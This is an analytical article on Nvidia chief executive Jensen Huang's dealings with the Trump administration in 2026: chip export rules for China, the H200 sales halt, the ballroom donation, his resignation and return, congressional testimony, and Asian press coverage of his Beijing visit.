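The administration had its own reasons for such a change. Trump and Xi had agreed on a one-year trade truce at their October meeting, and Trump said he had told Xi of the H200 decision and Xi had responded positively. The charge could also raise revenue for the government. According to press reports at the time, officials had also concluded that Huawei already offered systems that performed comparably, which would make the H200 less dangerous to sell.

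That last reason is difficult to separate from the lobbying, because Huang had made the same argument. Nvidia had told officials for months that Huawei was catching up and that American restrictions were helping it. Officials may have reached the same view from their own intelligence, which would have been lucky for Nvidia, or Huang may have persuaded them. Spending reports and visitors' logs would not show that persuasion.

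Government officials held different views on selling the chips to China. On the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, federal prosecutors in Texas announced charges against people they accused of smuggling H100s and H200s there.

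## What happened to Nvidia's access after the visit

Huang's closeness to Trump helped him recover his job in November 2026, but it brought Nvidia no known relaxation of US chip rules after the Beijing visit. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between late July and late October, under the approval Trump had given in December 2025. In November, Nvidia stopped those shipments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad.

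| Date in 2026 | Huang and the administration | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1 June | Two weeks after the Beijing visit | US says its ban covers Chinese companies abroad, as it already did |
| 24 September | Sits at the head table at Trump's dinner for Xi | No reported change |
| 12 November | Resigns | No change |
| 16 November | Out of office | BIS files its rule on remote access |
| 17 November | Out of office | Nvidia announces the end of its licensed shipments |
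| 23 November | Returns after Trump intervenes | US blacklists Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary |
| 1 and 3 December | Testifies to Congress | No sign that shipments have restarted |

### From June to the September dinner

Around 1 June, soon after the visit, the US government said that its chip ban reached Chinese companies abroad. This added nothing to the law, although it looked like a setback for Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule published in November, describes this as an existing requirement. The requirement covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore needed the same licence as its parent in Beijing. A Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent computing time to ByteDance, because ByteDance would never receive the chips.

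Huang kept his standing in Washington through the summer. Axios (2026), which interviewed him in July, called him "influential with the Trump administration". On 24 September he attended Trump's state dinner for Xi in Washington. Trump had hosted only one other state dinner in his second term, for King Charles and Queen Camilla, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says* (2026).

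At the dinner, Huang and Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, sat at the head table with the two presidents and their wives. Taiwan's NOWnews (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post for the seating, noted in its headline that chips had vanished from the summit's agenda. Selling H200s required the consent of both governments, so the dinner should have helped if Nvidia had lacked personal access to their leaders.

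The two leaders may have discussed chips without announcing it, and a conversation at dinner could have sped up some of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China that autumn. But any help was small, since Beijing was still holding back about 600,000 H200s in early November. Su's presence also suggests that Trump was honouring the American chip industry in general, since AMD had received the same export terms as Nvidia.

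### The $25 million for Trump's ballroom

In October 2026 the Washington Post obtained a confidential list of donors to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. It showed $25 million each from Nvidia and Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says*). The figure came out five months after the Beijing visit, but Nvidia had committed the money before the visit, in October 2025, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). If the gift influenced a decision on chips, the most likely one is the H200 approval two months after that commitment.

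Huang described the request under oath on 1 December 2026. He said "someone from the White House contacted someone on my team" and described what other donors had given. Nvidia's board chose the top tier, he said, and it "didn't occur to me to say that it wasn't appropriate". He denied that the gift was related to the chip decision. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Post that the company's support for the country was independent of its business interests.

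Accounts differ on who asked Nvidia for the gift. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after the interview that the administration had sought it before approving the chip sales, according to The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026). Meeks also said that Trump had solicited it personally, but the transcript does not support this. Huang testified of the person who asked, "I don't know who did, but it wasn't him," according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026). NBC News, citing one unnamed person, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a longtime Trump fundraiser, according to The Intellectualist's *Nvidia Sought Secrecy for $25 Million Trump Ballroom Donation, Records Show* (2026). O'Rourke works outside government, but the White House's pledge form listed her as its main contact, so she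 could fit Huang's description.

Nvidia asked for anonymity, and the White House left it off the list of 37 donors it published that November. But Huang had already told reporters on 28 October 2025 that Nvidia was contributing and that he was "delighted to be part of it", though he didn't disclose the amount. The request for anonymity is weak evidence of whether Nvidia wanted a favour, because a donor who wants one needs only the recipient to know about the gift.

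The timing looks bad for both sides. The White House asked Nvidia for money while Trump was deciding how much of a very large market it could enter, which would have made the request hard to refuse. Still, Apple and others gave the same amount, and Nvidia did not get what it most wanted, permission to sell Blackwell chips in China. Three days after confirming the gift, Huang said that decision was up to Trump, who refused. Bloomberg first reported on 21 November that officials were considering allowing sales of the weaker H200 there.

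Huang's testimony also contains better evidence of what his access achieved in 2025. He said that Trump first asked for 50% of the revenue from the H200, and that they settled on 25%. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of the chips, so the lower rate saved it about $600 million if the charge applied to the full selling price. Huang had also bargained directly with Trump over the H20 and secured a lower charge. He obtained nothing comparable after the Beijing visit.

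### The resignation and the November rule

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia's chips. The relationship bears on export policy because US authorities were investigating whether Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, and because the executive was suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence.

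Huang denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China or that the executive was a spy. He also said he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. Beijing denies the spying allegation.

Three days after the resignation, BIS announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It filed the text on 16 November and the rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. The rule has two main licence requirements:

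- **By user.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- **By country.** An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

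The two requirements can overlap. The examples below assume advanced chips and, where a Chinese company rents them, a significant volume of computing power.

| Example | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys chips and rents them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, under both requirements |
| A Malaysian company buys chips for local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company equips its own Malaysian data centre for local customers | No, if it meets the reporting requirements |
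| The same American company rents those chips to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the user |
| A Japanese data centre rents chips to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the user |
| A Japanese data centre runs product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

The exemption for recommender systems means ByteDance could still rent chips abroad to choose which videos to show TikTok users, but a data centre would need a licence to let it train a large language model on those chips. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting significant computing power to a Chinese company after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one. Those that carry on without a licence risk losing access to American chips.

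BIS promises to review applications under the user requirement case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. But the prospect of an uncertain review may make a Chinese tenant unattractive to a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia stood to lose sales to such data centres that it would not have recorded as Chinese revenue.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. That could help Nvidia by limiting the companies that might replace it in China. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the new restrictions went against what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) in the state-backed Global Times.

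Huang's resignation probably did not cause the rule. Morrison Foerster says that lawyers had generally expected some of its provisions, and officials could hardly have drafted the rest in four days. They may have found the rule easier to publish while he was out of office.

The rule's authorship suggests that Huang's usual contacts would not have helped him much. He told Congress that his two main contacts in the administration were Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes these rules, so this unusual credit implies that people outside the Commerce Department had taken charge of this part of chip policy, despite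 Nvidia's efforts to lobby the department.

### The end of H200 shipments

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its acting chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, such as the H200, to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the latest quarter.

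Huang had told investors in May to expect "nothing", far less than the $2.4 billion in sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 H200s, four times the number ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received by August. It was about half of Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the quarter before the H20 restriction of April 2025. Nvidia had left the $2.4 billion out of its forecast, and it accounts for almost a third of the $7.8 billion by which revenue beat that forecast, but only 2% of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

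The licences Huang had lobbied for eventually produced some business, which Nvidia gave up while Washington still allowed it. The November rule concerns data centres abroad and five other countries, and does not withdraw the H200 licences for China. On 23 November, Trump said in an interview broadcast by CNBC that Huang had permission to sell the H200 and older chips. ChinaTechNews reposted the interview as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

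Nvidia most likely halted the sales because of political risk. It announced the halt on the same day that its board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia was under investigation over chips that reached China illegally, and it had little to gain by defending a legal trade worth 2% of its data-centre sales. Beijing's rationing would also have made the sales easier to give up.

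Nvidia again left sales to data centres in China out of its forecast. It had done the same before selling $2.4 billion of chips there, so only Kress's statement showed that the sales had ended.

There was no sign by 4 December that the shipments had restarted. After his return, Huang kept defending licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence, EconoTimes reported, but his written statement to the Senate on 3 December did not mention resuming them. He could presumably propose a restart without new permission from Washington, but the proposal would have to get past the new committee and Beijing would have to let the chips in.

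### How Huang got his job back

When Kress spoke on 17 November, Huang seemed to have little chance of returning. He had written on X that day that he would come back if invited. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told the earnings call that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him, but it reinstated him six days later.

Trump had pressed for this in the meantime. He told CNBC that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", and that its members had asked the government for assurance about the threat to national security. "We gave them assurance," he said, "at least with everything we know". Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to make officials available to reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman.

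Nvidia's directors had other reasons to reconsider. Technology shares had fallen sharply that week, and Trump said the sell-off had probably affected his own thinking too. Investors would have welcomed Huang back without White House prompting. But only the government could tell the board whether its former chief executive was a security risk, and the board changed its mind after the government had done so. The case that Trump's help was decisive is therefore strong, although most of the evidence comes from Trump and Huang.

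The help did not extend to chip policy. On the day Huang returned, the United States put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026), a Reuters story. The remote-access rule stayed in force. Trump called Huang a genius who needed protection, but said in the same interview that Nvidia would not be allowed to sell Blackwell chips to China.

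Trump could help Huang keep his job with little harm to his own China policy. He only had to persuade a board that already had good commercial reasons to agree. Relaxing the chip rules would have meant overruling the Treasury and his own National Security Council a week after they had written the new rule, while both parties in Congress were demanding tighter limits.

Trump also said that he and Xi discussed Huang during their November meetings. By his account, Xi called Huang brilliant but "really doesn't know much about him". Only Trump has described this conversation, but it suggests that Huang had not formed a personal relationship with Xi through a reception in Beijing and a dinner in Washington.

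### Testimony to Congress

On 1 December, the chairmen and senior Democrats of two House committees interviewed Huang under oath in a closed session. The Select Committee on the CCP released the transcript three days later in *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Huang said he spoke with Trump only a handful of times a year, usually by telephone, and met Lutnick about as often. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said of Trump. He generally took the calls alone. He also said he routinely deleted messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any with Trump or Lutnick. As a result, there may be no full record of what he asked for. The best available test of his influence is what the government did after he spoke to Trump, and in 2025 it twice did roughly what he wanted.

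Huang acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but denied that they had asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby Trump for sales of the H200 or Blackwell. When Meeks asked whether the former Megaspeed executive had made such requests, Huang replied, "Absolutely not, sir." His denial about the officials is easy to believe for the H200, since Beijing spent most of 2026 keeping that chip out, but Beijing would have had more reason to want Blackwell.

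The two Republican chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in Huang's interview, or about one every three minutes over nearly 12 hours. They accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security and called for new export-control legislation before the end of the year, according to Prokerala's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

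At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, attacked Huang's access to Trump. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) shows that he began by asking about the ballroom gift and the 2025 dinner at Mar-a-Lago, which reportedly cost $1 million a plate. Huang confirmed the $25 million gift but said it was for the "United States ballroom", not Trump's. Tim Scott, the chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matters under investigation, according to Hendrix's transcript.

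Huang's prepared statement was more cautious than his earlier campaign against the controls. He still wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, but he wrote that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply. He also announced that the chief security officer would report directly to him, and listed new posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence.

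A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that a Republican senator was demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. Those letters could test Huang's defence that the company did not know of any diversion.

CBS News alleged that Lutnick and a senior official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news". On 3 December, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for his impeachment. The Senate Banking Committee expects Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

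Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer has promised to investigate Huang, other Nvidia executives and the administration. Meeks expects more questions about sales of the H20 and H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). An official who granted Nvidia another concession would have to explain it to congressional committees, probably under oath.

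## How Asian media connected the remark with the visit

On 20 May 2026, the day Huang spoke, CNBC ran a photograph of him in Beijing above his remark and said further down that the visit had settled little about the H200. In Asia, an Associated Press story from Hong Kong contrasted Huang's reception in Beijing with Nvidia's poor sales, and a South Korean article mentioned both the visit and the remark without linking them. Neither story argues that Huang spoke as he did because the visit had failed. Nvidia's unchanged forecasts count against that explanation, though readers can easily infer it.

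### The photograph above the story

Brendan Smialowski took the picture for the news agency AFP. The caption says that Huang "waves after a welcome ceremony" for Trump at the Great Hall of the People on 14 May, and doesn't mention chips or Huawei. The Brazilian site Ubiratã Online kept the caption when it reposted the report, so its text begins with the ceremony, followed immediately by the remark.

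The choice of photograph probably meant nothing, since picture editors like recent photographs and Huang's trip had just produced many. But it still affects how other outlets reuse the story. A translator working from the top of the page first sees Huang as Trump's guest in Beijing, then reads about his loss of the Chinese market. Software that summarises the page could merge the caption with the opening sentence. An article in Vietnamese or Korean could therefore connect the two events even though nobody at the outlet had decided to.

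CNBC's own text also connects the remark with the visit, but on weak grounds. CNBC wrote that the visit "did little to clarify" whether China would admit the H200, and cited the US trade representative's comment that the talks had not covered export controls. It took this as a sign that any significant easing of restrictions on the chip might be distant. But Washington had already eased its restrictions, and the missing permission was Beijing's, so even a faithful translation would have misled readers about which government was holding up the chip.

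### Hopes before the ceremony

Journalists and investors had attributed a commercial purpose to Huang's trip before the ceremony. On 13 May, Semafor's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China* reported that his late inclusion raised the possibility of a deal to end the impasse over chip sales. It quoted a former Taiwanese legislator who thought Trump wanted Huang at the table as a "bargaining chip".

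The legislator's phrase implies that Trump had something to trade. By May he had already approved the H200 and was unwilling to release Blackwell, so he had little more to offer Beijing. He could have threatened to withdraw the H200 licences, but Beijing was not letting companies use them anyway.

Investors in Hong Kong were more hopeful. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu soared on the news that Huang was going, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's CEO Joins Trump in China With AI in the Spotlight* (2026). Jian Shi Cortesi, a fund manager at GAM Investment Management in Zurich, said his presence could "raise odds" of Chinese models running on better Nvidia chips. Beijing "remains a holdup", however, according to the same article. Anyone who had bought the shares in that hope would have read Huang's remark a week later as bad news about the trip.

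### The articles that mention both

The Associated Press reported on 29 June that onlookers mobbed Huang when he went out for *zhajiangmian*, a Beijing noodle dish, during the summit, but that his fame had not helped him sell advanced chips in China. This contrast is the closest any of the Asian coverage comes to arguing for a link between the remark and the visit. The story attributes the poor sales first to American controls and then to Beijing's preference for Chinese chips, and it quotes the agency's own interview with Huang, in which he called his Chinese competitors "giants". It connects the visit with Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market, which was also the subject of his CNBC remark.

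The crowds Huang drew in May 2026 did not show what the Chinese government would let companies buy. His popularity had failed to produce sales before. According to a Reuters story reposted on ChinaTechNews, he posed for selfies, signed fans' leather jackets and praised Huawei during a trip to Beijing in July 2025. That same summer, Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20.

ABC News and ChinaTechNews ran the same Associated Press story under different headlines. ABC's headline was about stalled sales, while ChinaTechNews used *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*. A reader who saw both might think two outlets had independently noticed the same irony.

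The South Korean article, by 정 in iNews24, appeared on 16 September. Under a headline about whether Huang might find a way back into China, it reported that he would attend Trump's dinner for Xi in Washington. As background, it mentioned that Huang had travelled with Trump in May and attended Xi's banquet. The article ended with the CNBC interview, which 정 summarised as meaning that Nvidia had lost a considerable part of China's AI chip market. In the three paragraphs between the trip and the interview, 정 attributed Nvidia's difficulties to US controls, China's promotion of its own chips and China's limits on H200 imports. 정 did not suggest that the visit led to the remark.

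### October 2026

No known Vietnamese article from October connects the remark with the visit, though one may exist. There may also be Vietnamese, Korean, Chinese or Thai articles from May that do.

On October 13, China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reported new figures on the market Huang had described. Drawing on India's Economic Times, it said the research firm IDC had counted 678,000 Nvidia AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year, 44% fewer than a year earlier. The next day, TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gave the market shares, which 快科技 repeated in November without naming IDC.

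Together the figures imply a market of about 2 million cards in the half-year in which Huang said Nvidia had largely conceded it. Nvidia was still the largest supplier, with about 680,000 cards to Huawei's 560,000. Its shipments had fallen steeply from an estimated 1.2 million a year earlier, but by less than "largely conceded" suggests, probably because the count includes old stock.

### Huang as a go-between

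Much of the Asian coverage in the autumn focused on Huang's access to the two presidents. In South Korea, Lee (2026) wrote in *젠슨 황 엔비디아 CEO, 트럼프·시진핑 국빈 만찬 참석한다* on 17 September that Huang's presence at the White House dinner would add weight to talks on AI chips, which she called a central agenda item. A week later, the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reported in its headline about the dinner that chips had disappeared from the agenda.

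Press interest in Huang's travel grew again in November, when Trump was about to return to China and the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had broken. On 10 November, in *Vướng bê bối, CEO NVIDIA có tháp tùng ông Trump*, Đỗ (2026) asked in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên whether Huang would join Trump this time, as Elon Musk and other executives were expected to. Two days later, the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera wrote in *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* that Huang's presence in Beijing in May "mattered for Nvidia" because the company was struggling to get the H200 approved.

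Al Jazeera's claim can mean that Nvidia had a lot at stake in Beijing, which is certainly true, or that Huang's presence made a difference. The first small H200 shipments went to China in July, about two months after the visit, so a delayed effect is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Beijing also had its own reason to admit the chips, since its AI companies were short of computing power.

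Other outlets used Huang's troubles to judge where relations between the two countries were heading:

- In Thailand, Bangkokbiznews' *‘วิกฤติเอ็นวิเดีย’ บททดสอบข้อตกลงสงบศึกการค้า‘สหรัฐ-จีน’* (2026) called the Nvidia crisis a test of the trade truce on 13 November, the day after Huang resigned.
- On 15 November the Vietnamese technology site GenK asked who stood to gain from his departure, in GenK's *Jensen Huang rời NVIDIA “cả thế giới đều buồn* (2026).
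- In Malaysia, The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) predicted on 16 November that Washington's policy could harden. The US remote-access rule came out the same day.
- The Chinese state magazine Beijing Review published an opinion piece on his exit, Li (2026), in *Another Chip in the Wall*, on 23 November, which turned out to be the day Nvidia took him back.

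Huang's return was among the top trending topics on the Chinese social network Weibo, Reuters reported. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the rally in Asian technology shares showed that Huang could connect the Chinese and Western economies. But Chinese shares rose less than others because investors were betting that he could no longer do this as well. In Vietnam, VnExpress' *Lý do Tổng thống Trump can thiệp để 'giải cứu' Jensen Huang* (2026) examined Trump's motives, citing an Associated Press journalist's view that Trump feared a Chinese company might hire Huang.

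Mainland Chinese technology sites focused more on the market than on Huang's travels. 快科技's article of 23 November blamed export controls for strengthening Nvidia's Chinese rivals, much as Huang had, but mentioned neither the Beijing visit nor the CNBC interview. It quoted a different warning from Huang, that it would be a danger sign for Nvidia and American technology if DeepSeek released first on Huawei's platform. On 4 December, Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026) covered the congressional hearings and the end of South-east Asia's role as a relay for Chinese computing. It also reported that Trump had told the New York Times he might withdraw his support for Huang if new information emerged.

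Most of these articles rely on the same few sources. 정 draws on Reuters, the *Financial Times* and CNBC; VnExpress on the Associated Press and CNBC; and Huxiu on Reuters and the *New York Times*. So if several of them give the same impression of Huang and China, their agreement is weak evidence that the writers reached it independently.

### Five ways to read the two events

The table lists what one would expect if each reading were correct. Some readings come from the press or from Huang himself, while others are inferences from the order of events.

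| Reading | Where it comes from | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The visit failed and Huang was admitting it | Inference; the Associated Press contrast comes closest | Nvidia expected less from China after the visit than before it |
| Huang was putting pressure on Washington | Inference from his lobbying | He blamed US rules and wanted something that Washington could still grant |
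| Beijing, not Washington, now decides | Stated in part by Advisor Perspectives, 정 and the Associated Press | H200 sales rise and fall with Chinese approvals |
| Huang was managing investors' expectations | Huang described the advice; the motive is an inference | Forecasts leave China out, and any sales come as a bonus |
| The date was simply that of the quarterly results | Inference from the calendar | He would have given the interview without the visit, and said similar things at other times |

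### Was Huang admitting that the visit had failed?

The visit failed to win import approval for the H200, but Huang's remark does not seem to have been an admission of that failure, because Nvidia's expectations did not fall between the ceremony and the interview. The company excluded Chinese data-centre sales from its 20 May forecast, as it had from the previous one. Huang had also described the same loss in October 2025, seven months before the visit.

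The six-day gap also fits poorly with this reading. After six days, Huang could see that the two governments had announced nothing on chips, but he couldn't yet know that the visit had achieved nothing, because Chinese officials could still have approved the H200 in the following weeks. If he had been waiting for an answer from Beijing, he had good reason not to declare the market lost so soon.

IDC's figures are consistent with a decline that began before the visit. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% over a half-year that was almost three-quarters over when Huang reached Beijing. He was describing a loss that had built up since the first export controls in 2022.

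The reading is right in one respect, since Huang could hardly have told investors on 20 May to "expect nothing" if Xi had approved large H200 imports on 14 May. The lack of a breakthrough allowed him to repeat what he had already been saying, but it gave him no new reason to say it.

### Was he putting pressure on Washington?

According to Hilton, Huang presented the Chinese companies' move to Huawei as a direct result of Washington's limits. He has continued to make that argument. An Associated Press story of 2 December, carried by ABC News as *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), described him as "standing firm" between his two congressional hearings.

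It is less clear what Huang wanted from Washington in May, since Nvidia already had licences to sell the H200 in China. He could still have sought permission to sell Blackwell there, or help against bills in Congress that would restrict sales further. In CNBC's account, he asked for neither and said only that Nvidia would be "more than delighted" to serve China again.

The remark also had a weakness as lobbying, because an official who believed that Huawei had already won the Chinese market might conclude that looser rules would come too late to help. Huang would presumably answer that the United States could still lose other countries' markets in the same way, but he does not make that case in the quoted parts of the interview.

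The US government tightened its rules in November, but that is poor evidence about whether Huang was trying to apply pressure, since lobbyists often fail. His habits are a better guide. He had been blaming the controls in public for at least a year, so it would have been surprising if he had discussed China on CNBC without doing so again. Nothing suggests that he saved the argument for the week after the Beijing visit.

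### Does Beijing now decide?

Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales in China between February and November 2026. The chips entered China only when Beijing allowed it, five months after the first American licences and with no known change in the American terms. If Washington had been the obstacle, sales should have started soon after the licences.

According to 정's subheading, the United States had allowed H200 exports, but China was restricting the chips' entry. This reading contradicts Huang, who blamed Washington. It also explains why travelling with Trump did so little for Nvidia. Trump could offer Huang a seat on the plane and an introduction to Xi, but the decision to admit the chips was up to the Chinese government, which had its own chip industry to protect.

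That reading covers only part of Nvidia's Chinese business. Washington still bars Blackwell, so Beijing has had no chance to accept or refuse it. Washington also controls much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Huxiu, Huang told Congress that there is "basically no difference" between a Chinese company using chips in Singapore remotely and holding them. On that view, the American rule of 16 November closed part of the Chinese market that Beijing had not touched. A day later, Nvidia announced its decision to stop H200 shipments, which meant that even Chinese approval would no longer be enough.

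Chinese companies have responded to Washington as well as to Beijing. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Huxiu says companies care more about security of supply because they are less certain of getting computing power abroad. DeepSeek has released production-grade code for running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. MiniMax designed its M4 model with Ascend and Alibaba's T-Head chips in mind.

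### Investors and the calendar

Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had set "all of our guidance" on the assumption of no Chinese approvals, and the published forecasts match his account. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to late October was in addition to the forecast.

In May, however, Nvidia had not yet sold an H200 in China, so an honest forecast would have looked the same as a deliberately low one. The August forecast is better evidence, because Nvidia had by then made its first small shipments to China and still left the country out. It evidently preferred to exclude sales that Beijing could stop at any time, whatever the latest news, and a single diplomatic visit was unlikely to change that policy.

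Huang was cautious about China but not about the rest of Nvidia's business. In the same interview, he said that a "many times larger company" was "not out of the question", and that Nvidia would use its growing cash first to support its suppliers. His overall message to shareholders was that Nvidia could grow enormously without China. That explains "expect nothing", though he hardly needed to praise Huawei to make the point.

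Nvidia's earnings schedule is enough to explain the date of Huang's remark. The company published its results on 20 May, and Huang spoke to CNBC afterwards. It had reported on the same quarter on 28 May the year before. Large listed companies normally announce such dates weeks ahead, so this one was probably set before Huang joined Trump's trip at the last minute. If he had stayed at home, he would almost certainly still have talked to CNBC that day, and an interviewer would still have had good reason to ask about China.

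His October 2025 statement supports this, since it followed neither a trip to Beijing with Trump nor quarterly results. The trip and the results therefore explain the timing of his 20 May remark but not its content, since he had been saying the same thing for months.

Several of these readings can be true at once. Huang could reassure investors and criticise the export controls in the same answer, on a date set by Nvidia's results. Beijing's control over imports is also consistent with a visit that brought no approval. But that control means more pressure on Washington could not have released the H200, so Huang would have had reason to press Washington only if he was already thinking about Blackwell or the bills in Congress.
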